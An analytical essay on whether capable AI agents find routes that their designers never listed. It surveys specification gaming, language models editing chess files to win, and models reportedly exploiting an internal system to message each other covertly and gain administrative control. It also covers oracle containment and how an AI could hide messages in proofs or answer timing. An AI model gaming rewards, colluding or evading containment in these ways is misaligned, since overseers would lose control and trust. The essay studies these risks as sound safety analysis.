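Thompson then looked for cells that could be fixed at a constant output without affecting the result. He found that the circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connecting path by which to influence the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. Fixing any of those in one corner had only a small effect, such as a stray pulse or a short delay. Fixing another did severe damage, even though the result of its logical operation wasn't sent anywhere. That cell had two active connections running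 through it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, attributes the effect to electromagnetic coupling. Thompson mentioned this only as a possibility, alongside interaction through the power-supply wiring. Later tests showed that the unconnected cells lie beside or on the paths of signals whose timing is critical, so holding them constant probably changes those signals' delays.

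No one yet fully understands how the circuit measures time. Each tone alternates between a high and a low voltage. No one could detect any activity in the circuit during the high part, yet the output settled on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of that part ending. Bird and Layzell suggest parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit's wires and components, as an explanation. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

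In principle, Thompson could have listed every design before starting, since each was a string of 1,800 bits. But an engineer reading the list would have treated the cells as logic gates and assumed that unconnected cells did nothing, and so would have missed some of the designs' effects.

No design could damage the chip by joining two outputs, because all the connections inside the chip run in one direction. This one bound did hold, so Thompson could let the algorithm try any design without checking it first.

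### Can a simulation produce a new sensor?

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a truly new sensor in a simulation. The experimenter has to program how each stimulus affects each sensor. Simulating everything would take too much computation, so the experimenter leaves out stimuli that seem irrelevant. The algorithm can then choose only among the interactions that the experimenter supplied. In the physical experiment, nobody had to supply the radio waves. They think a device can develop a new sensor if it is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus. Such parts are much like the ones Taylor describes, which have several physical properties.

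They know of only one earlier device that met these conditions, which the cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate and passed a current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it was weak. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, without specifying what should grow. After about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Pask also grew versions that detected magnetism or acidity.

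Many of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected are about simulations that surprised their programmers, and they are a good test of the argument. In one, soft-bodied creatures evolved to have very few cells. The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies, so parts of these creatures sank into the ground between steps, and the program pushed them out again with enough force to carry them along. In another, an algorithm was designing a system to stop aircraft landing on a ship. It produced designs with a braking force too large for the computer to store, which the program sometimes read as zero. The simulator then rated the landing as the gentlest possible, although the force would have destroyed the aircraft.

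These exploits used new effects but no new sensors. An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria came closer to involving one. Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs. The organisms evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test, which hid their speed.

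Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions. The organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some passed the test by luck and reproduced faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking each line of descent and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

The organisms had, in effect, evolved a way to detect that they were being tested, but through an input that Ofria had given them. These stories are consistent with Bird and Layzell's claim if it is about what the code allows, because no simulated creature detected a signal that its program didn't deliver. But code can allow interactions that its author never intended, so a list based on the author's intentions may be incomplete.

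Two of the stories involve behaviors that researchers believed they had ruled out. One team was collecting ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the algorithm produced one that flipped over and walked on its elbows. Another team disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could only push a box around. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and became wedged inside. Both teams had relied on an intuition about what robots can do, whereas Thompson's bound rested on how the chip was wired.

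### Legal moves with effects outside the game

In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing an extremely distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

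The rules put no limit on how far away a player could move, so a complete list of moves would have included this one. Someone analysing the game would have dismissed it as useless, because a distant mark doesn't help form a line near the other pieces. It won only because the opponents were programs running on computers with finite memory, which couldn't store an infinite board. The proofs about solved games also leave out effects like these memory limits.

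A program can also affect the software that scores it. In one test of GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, the scoring software compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the software gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. In another project, the scoring limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes almost no processor time.

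In a more recent case, the company Sakana AI built an agent to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. Sakana checked each new program by comparing its output with that of the original. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* explains that the original program left its answer in memory. One of the agent's programs returned that answer without doing any calculation. Independent researchers discovered this after Sakana had released the work.

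### Language models that changed the record

The safety group Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. The models had access to the computer running the game. According to Fortune (2025), they played black and entered their moves through a command line. TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025, and gave each model a text box for its reasoning.

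OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of trials. While losing one game, it wrote that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that recorded the position, and Stockfish resigned. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3-mini didn't try to cheat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers prompted them.

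The researchers regard these rates as approximate because companies change their models without announcing it. The rates for o1-preview were higher in an early version of the test and later fell, possibly because OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. R1's rate may be too low because heavy public demand made its service unreliable during the study.

Stockfish would be expected to beat a language model at chess, but it failed to beat o1-preview in 6% of trials because the model could take actions other than chess moves.

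Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, tried a similar test with tic-tac-toe. Three models playing X received a written description of this position:

```
O X O
X O X
. . .
```

It is X's turn, but O can complete a diagonal at either bottom corner and X can block only one. All three legal moves therefore lose to a perfect opponent. The description also listed some files and the commands for editing them. The game didn't exist, so Malmqvist recorded what each model said it would do. The table shows how often the models chose to edit a file.

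| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Aim to win | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Aim to win, as an "evil" player | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| Do anything to win | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| Never consider a losing move | 3% | 0% | 0% |

When told never to consider a losing move, each model chose to quit the game more than half the time.

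*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adapted Palisade's experiment for newer models and added an honest way to win, which was to trade points for hints. In both chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated more often when each hint took more points. Gemini 3 Pro was the most likely to cheat and GPT-5 the least. In tic-tac-toe without hints, each model cheated either almost always or almost never.

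In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) considered the earlier chess and tic-tac-toe tests too toy-like and built eight new settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model they tested exploited such opportunities at least some of the time in most settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded successful reasoning, and the training raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%.

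It is debatable whether these models were cheating. Some readers of the Palisade study argued that editing a file is an ordinary thing to do on a computer, and that the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. The answer affects how we judge the models' character, but not whether the domain is rich, because the models could edit the file either way.

Malmqvist put the editing commands in the description, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues planned every loophole in advance, so their rates measure how often a model takes a route that researchers already know about. This is another reason their experiments are weaker evidence of richness. The evolved radio and the deleted answer files surprised the people running those experiments, so they are better evidence of how many routes a list is likely to miss.

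### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often a search finds something its designers left out, because researchers mostly report the cases that surprised them. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't count the experiments in which nothing unexpected happened. METR has a better figure for one model, o3, which tried to get a high score in an unintended way in between 1% and 2% of its attempts at two sets of tasks. But such counts include known tricks as well as new ones, and leave out any the evaluators missed.

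The collection is still good evidence that unlisted routes exist and that finding them doesn't take much intelligence. Thompson's algorithm tested a tiny fraction of the possible designs by random variation and selection. The tic-tac-toe network played its distant moves without understanding why they won. A more capable agent could also study how a system works and deliberately look for weak points, so these experiments probably understate what it would find in the same domain.

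But many of the routes were fragile. Replacing the transistors in one of Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30%. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit also made occasional errors when the chip was several degrees hotter or colder than during evolution. An agent planning a long chain of actions could not rely on effects like these.

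Thompson's population recovered quickly, though. Another of its circuits scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. Fragility may therefore reflect how little the conditions varied during evolution, and it offers little protection against a harm that needs to happen only once.

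Researchers usually fixed flaws in their setups after a surprising result revealed them. In another story from Lehman and colleagues, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, but the algorithm found a different violation of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

A similar sequence of events has since occurred with much stronger agents. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that OpenAI models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company removed the models' access and fixed the flaws they had used, but within days they had found another way to communicate through the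 same system.

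## Measurements of what extra ability buys in different domains

The evolved circuits and programs found routes nobody had listed, but we can't infer from this how many more a smarter agent would find. A domain may hold countless unlisted routes and very few that any agent could discover or steer. Yudkowsky's pebble, from Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, is an example. Moving a 100-gram pebble ten metres closer to the Moon for a year would shift the Moon by less than a millionth of the width of a proton. If most unlisted routes are like this one, a domain could be too large to search, and a brilliant agent could still do little better in it than a competent one.

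How much extra ability helps varies a great deal between games. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can play as well as anyone. In chess, stronger players keep beating weaker ones at every level yet reached. In roulette with a fair wheel, ability doesn't help. People disagree about which of these games real-world domains resemble.

### The case for ceilings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to how far AI can surpass people at other tasks. Machines far outplay humans at chess because humans calculate slowly, they say, and speed matters that much in few real-world tasks. In many real-world tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at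 forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Their comparison allows the humans to work in teams and use simple automated tools.

If politics and conversation are narrow domains, a good human team could foresee most of what an AI might achieve through them, and the team's threat model would have fewer gaps.

Their idea of irreducible error has a simple mathematical form. The Brier score of a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p and somebody forecasts f, the expected score is

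p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose p is 0.7. Someone who forecasts 60% expects a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster, who forecasts 70%, expects 0.21. No amount of intelligence can bring the expected score below 0.21 with the same information. But p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Better information might show that half of these 70% events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, which would bring the expected score down to about 0.15.

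*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak and Edelman, makes a similar argument about plans. Complex weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but further ahead they do no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect extra ability to be similarly unhelpful for plans that take years and depend on many other people, so they conclude that AI will have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They also argue that an AI with long-term plans would have to compete against humans who have AI tools of their own.

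Barak and Edelman take part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%. The test results are some evidence about differences between people, but little evidence about an agent outside the human range.

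Noise also limits plans less than it limits predictions, because an agent can correct its course. A driver can't predict the traffic a hundred miles ahead but usually arrives anyway. Many harmful plans are also short, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass humans at hacking.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast its effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. Slow adoption would give society more time to prepare, but it wouldn't limit what one agent could do in an organisation that had already adopted AI.

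### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions as professional forecasters. The table shows how a team of the best bots scored against a team of professionals, in points per question. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The results come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the intervals from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

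| Season | Bots' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | |

The bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the summer difference about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still have a slight edge, since four of the ten beat every bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans. By August 2026, when he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he had changed his mind. Bots then held five of the top ten places in that summer's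 Metaculus Cup.

A second benchmark gives a similar result on weaker evidence. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts that are no longer updated.

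ForecastBench also includes questions from prediction markets, and gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price. We would expect this result if markets were close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but also if nobody had yet built a good enough forecaster.

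The prediction about forecasting has held so far. A critique called *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the forecasting and persuasion predictions as falsified or soon to be, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for a tie with trained humans. The test is whether the bots now stop improving. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years.

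In a later post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander tries to estimate where the limit lies. Always guessing 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25. Prediction markets improve on that by only 0.04 for sports, whose organisers try to keep matches even, but Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13 for mostly geopolitical questions. Their remaining error is about 0.12, due partly to chance and partly to ignorance. Alexander uses rates of improvement from earlier advances, including computer chess, to guess how much is due to ignorance. By his estimate, if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. He admits that the inputs are rough, but they suggest a ceiling not very far above human level.

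Narayanan and Kapoor, like Barak and Edelman, compare AI with humans who have tools, but those humans may not keep their advantage for long. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, one of the researchers reports that adding a human to the AI made its predictions worse.

Even a firm limit on forecasting would not be a limit on what an agent can achieve by acting. Tournament questions are about events the forecaster doesn't control, whereas an agent pursuing an outcome can avoid unpredictable routes and choose one whose next few steps it understands.

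### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

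AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversations did. The human persuaders managed less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
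| Elite debaters after coaching* | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*The lead in this row is over the AI in the same experiment.

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They improved so little that it could have been chance.

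An average can conceal a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The best of the 318 estimates was four points below the AI's. Within each group, the standard deviation between people was only about 0.7 points. Someone who had studied only humans might have wrongly concluded that skill hardly matters in persuasion and that no agent could do much better. Someone could make the same mistake with the Swedish test scores.

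The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters in few real-world tasks, but it mattered here, in one of the two areas they chose as examples. The AI won by making factual arguments, as debaters do, but many more of them, so it didn't need an unlisted route.

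In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversations, while canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

These results don't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. The AI's effect on opinions also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

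The fading of the persuasive effect would not help much if the person had to act only once, for example by approving an agent's request that same afternoon. The participants also could not reliably spot falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied. But they were paid volunteers discussing policy with strangers, and a trained reviewer who knows that an AI wants something may be harder to persuade.

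### Checkable and open-ended work

The gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe appears in the scores of a single model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* It scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Both benchmarks test work that skilled people do for a living, but the mathematics problems have definite answers.

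Checkability may explain much of this difference, since developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers. But freelance projects can also involve unfamiliar software, large files and a client's taste, so a low score may reflect poor tools as much as any limit on what intelligence can do.

Whatever its cause, the gap is unstable. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about four doublings in thirteen months. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 had risen from about 5% to nearly 100% in fourteen months. Scores on the open-ended test are still lower, but they show no sign yet of a ceiling below human level.

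Small gains on single tasks can also make a large difference on routes that require several tasks. Suppose a route to some harm consists of five jobs, each about as hard as a typical freelance project, and success at one doesn't affect the others. An agent that succeeds at each job 2.5% of the time would complete all five about once in 100 million attempts. At 21%, it would do so about once in 2,400 attempts, and at 41.3%, about once in 83.

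### One route is enough

A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI has to find only one plan that gives it a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would need to show that every such plan fails. The same objection applies to all these measurements, because an average score does not limit an agent's best result. Small chances add up over many routes, just as they did over many rounds for Plaut and colleagues' agent. If an agent can try 1,000 independent routes and each has a 0.1% chance of working, a benchmark that reports only the average would give it a score of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one route works is 63%.

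The calculation assumes that the agent can keep trying. If its overseers would shut it down after one failure, it has to choose a working route the first time. Picking the only one out of a million takes 13.8 nats of useful information, as measured by Zhu and Van Roy's bit-equivalent. The routes may also all fail for the same reason. For example, throwing a thousand different pebbles wouldn't move the Moon anywhere useful. The reader's objection therefore puts the burden of proof on people who claim a ceiling, but it doesn't show that a working route exists.

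A more direct measurement would keep the domain and the harm fixed and vary the agent's ability. Researchers could copy a company's computer network, add a dummy payroll file to represent whatever the company most wants to protect, and ask experts beforehand to list every route to the file. They would then give increasingly capable agents the same number of attempts each, and record whether each agent ever succeeded and how many of its successful routes were missing from the list. If the number of unlisted routes kept rising with ability, the domain would be rich in the way that matters for a threat model. If it stayed at zero, the list would deserve more trust, though a still stronger agent might find a new route. A similar study of persuasion would report the largest sacrifice any participant agreed to make, as well as the average change of opinion.

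## Domains made narrow on purpose: proof checkers, few-bit answers and verified software

Designers who can't list an agent's options can try to remove most of them. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores this idea through a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. They end up with the theorem-proving oracle that he uses as the benchmark in his one-in-three claim.

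### From answering questions to one bit

Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that its safety would depend on whether its builders could give it that goal and keep the goal stable. Alice then adds restrictions that should work even if the AI turns hostile, and Bob looks for a way the AI could get around each one.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers | Currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
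| Run it inside three layers of simulation and tell it nothing about the hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Tell it nothing about people | It can deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Let it send only a few bits | The timing of the answer carries information too |
| Control the timing, and ask only which of two policies is better | It can pick the policy that makes a future hostile AI more likely |
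| Accept only proofs of theorems chosen beforehand, have a checker output 0 or 1, then destroy the checker with thermite | "This complete system might actually work" |

The theorems are statements in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for almost all of mathematics. Under the earlier restrictions, the AI still chooses an answer that people will believe and act on. In the final system, no person reads what the AI writes, so it has nobody to persuade. A working checker will not output 1 for a false theorem.

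Bob then complains that the system is useless, because he wants an AI that could help protect the world from other superintelligences. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. Bob can't see how the answer would save anyone. Most of the work in his own field is thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so he guesses that the oracle would have put the field ahead by a week or a month. Alice could let the AI suggest theorems, but Bob objects that this would restore a rich output channel, through which the AI could slip a deadly trick into the design of a later AI.

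### How much a few bits can convey

An answer of k bits selects one of 2^k possible messages. Ten bits allow 1,024 messages, which a person could read in an afternoon. A page of 3,000 letters and spaces carries about 14,000 bits, and nobody could read all of the roughly 2^14,000 possible pages.

The timing of a one-bit verdict can carry extra information. If the verdict can arrive in any second of an hour, or not at all, there are 3,601 possibilities, which is about 11.8 bits. Alice's operators therefore have to release the verdict at a fixed time, whether or not the AI has finished.

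A sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a proof of a false statement, limits the AI further. The AI can submit or withhold a proof of a provable statement, but it can only fail on an unprovable one. If m of the statements the operators ask about are provable, the AI can produce 2^m patterns of verdicts. With ten statements, six of them provable, there are 64 patterns instead of 1,024.

The AI therefore can't lie about a theorem, but it can still choose which proofs to provide. With twenty provable theorems, it can choose among about a million patterns of proofs provided and withheld, enough to encode any four letters. A hostile AI would more plausibly try to steer its operators, for example by withholding every proof that would help a project it wanted them to abandon. The operators can limit this choice by requesting proofs in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. The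 AI then controls only when the series ends, so twenty provable theorems allow 21 patterns.

Such a system could also deliver a long answer one bit at a time without choosing it. Suppose engineers want a circuit that provably meets some specification, and they can describe any candidate in 1,000 bits. They can define the answer as the first suitable description in numerical order, then request a proof that each bit is 0 or that it is 1. Only one of the two proofs can exist for each bit, so the AI can withhold it but can't substitute a circuit of its own. The circuit may still have a flaw that the specification missed, but the AI did not select it for that flaw. The oracle is therefore more useful than Bob suggests, if people can write the specification.

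In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a looser arrangement for questions whose answers have no proofs. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that some message would get it released. Their low-bandwidth oracle may choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. One way to make the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers.

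For example, the list might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the question might be which company's shares will do best over the next week. The AI's reward is

R = (N − r) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen company achieves. With five companies, the best choice earns 1, the next 3/4, and the worst 0.

The AI must care only about the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two AIs could do the same by colluding. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the other five, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would verify the first answer and reward it before asking for the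 second.

A short list of answers doesn't limit what people do after hearing one. If investors trust the AI, it can make a company's shares rise by naming that company. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. Even a one-bit answer would be dangerous if the question were whether to release another AI. People would have to predict their own reactions to estimate how short a dangerous message could be, and Yudkowsky places the human brain well towards the rich end of his spectrum.

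### What the Riemann proof was worth

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

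The checking partly resembled Alice's arrangement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so people had fixed the theorem beforehand. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered. But Alpöge published the whole proof, while Alice would have released only the verdict.

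Some of the value does lie in the verdict. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a one-bit verdict of "true" would remove the "if" from all of them. Someone already 95% sure of the hypothesis would learn only 0.07 bits from that verdict.

Mathematicians also hope to learn new methods from a proof, and a proof checker's verdict contains none. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge released no accompanying paper in ordinary language, and that such a paper would run to 60,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to be shareable and give people understanding. Their argument is about what mathematicians should value and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann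 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked an earlier AI proof of a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and that one of them called its implications "staggering".

A proof that people can read can carry far more information than a verdict. The file that the checkers examined takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or about 490 billion bits, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). The rules of logic determine much of its content, but a proof's author still has free choices, such as which of two unrelated steps to put first. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 modules in the source code. With one free choice between two options in each module, an author could hide a message of 22 kilobytes, about as long as a magazine article. A checker would still accept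 the proof, because it tests only whether the steps are valid. There is no sign that Claude hid anything, but the proof had plenty of room for a message, since Alpöge himself bets that most of it is unnecessary.

Alice had predicted that her oracle could advance mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years, which sounds less extravagant now. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists other results from the same year, including a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took an AI 11 days, and OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, which also came with a Lean proof. But these results don't show what one-bit verdicts alone would have achieved, because the AI had a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to translate, and many of these systems' results came with papers for people to read.

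Bob could still ask how any of this saves the world. Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he says the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything people can test, including making AI better at making AI. Bob's objection remains strong for problems where nobody knows which theorem to ask for, which were common in his own field.

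### What a checker takes on trust

A verdict of 1 is only as reliable as the checker and the formal statement being proved. In Lean, a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. People have to trust the kernel, the compiler that translated it into machine code and the computer that runs it. They also have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misleading statement in his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as one of them, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is therefore false, although Lean accepts it as well formed. Someone who made the opposite mistake,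 and wrote a statement that was accidentally easy to prove, would get a 1 from the checker that meant very little.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. One recent Lean proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. If an AI writes the definitions as well as the proof, it has some influence over the question, which Alice's rule was supposed to prevent. Xena also warns that code supplied with a paper may not prove the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

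Kernels can also contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains that the disproof was invalid and relied on a kernel bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. The disproof had also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug of its own.

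After this episode, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If each of two checkers accepted one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million, but an agent trying to fool them would search for a proof that both accept.

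Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug that made a meaningless proof of Fermat's theorem look as though Lean had checked it. The bug affected Lean versions up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland lists for compiling the Riemann proof, so it was valuable that other, independently written programs had checked the exported copy.

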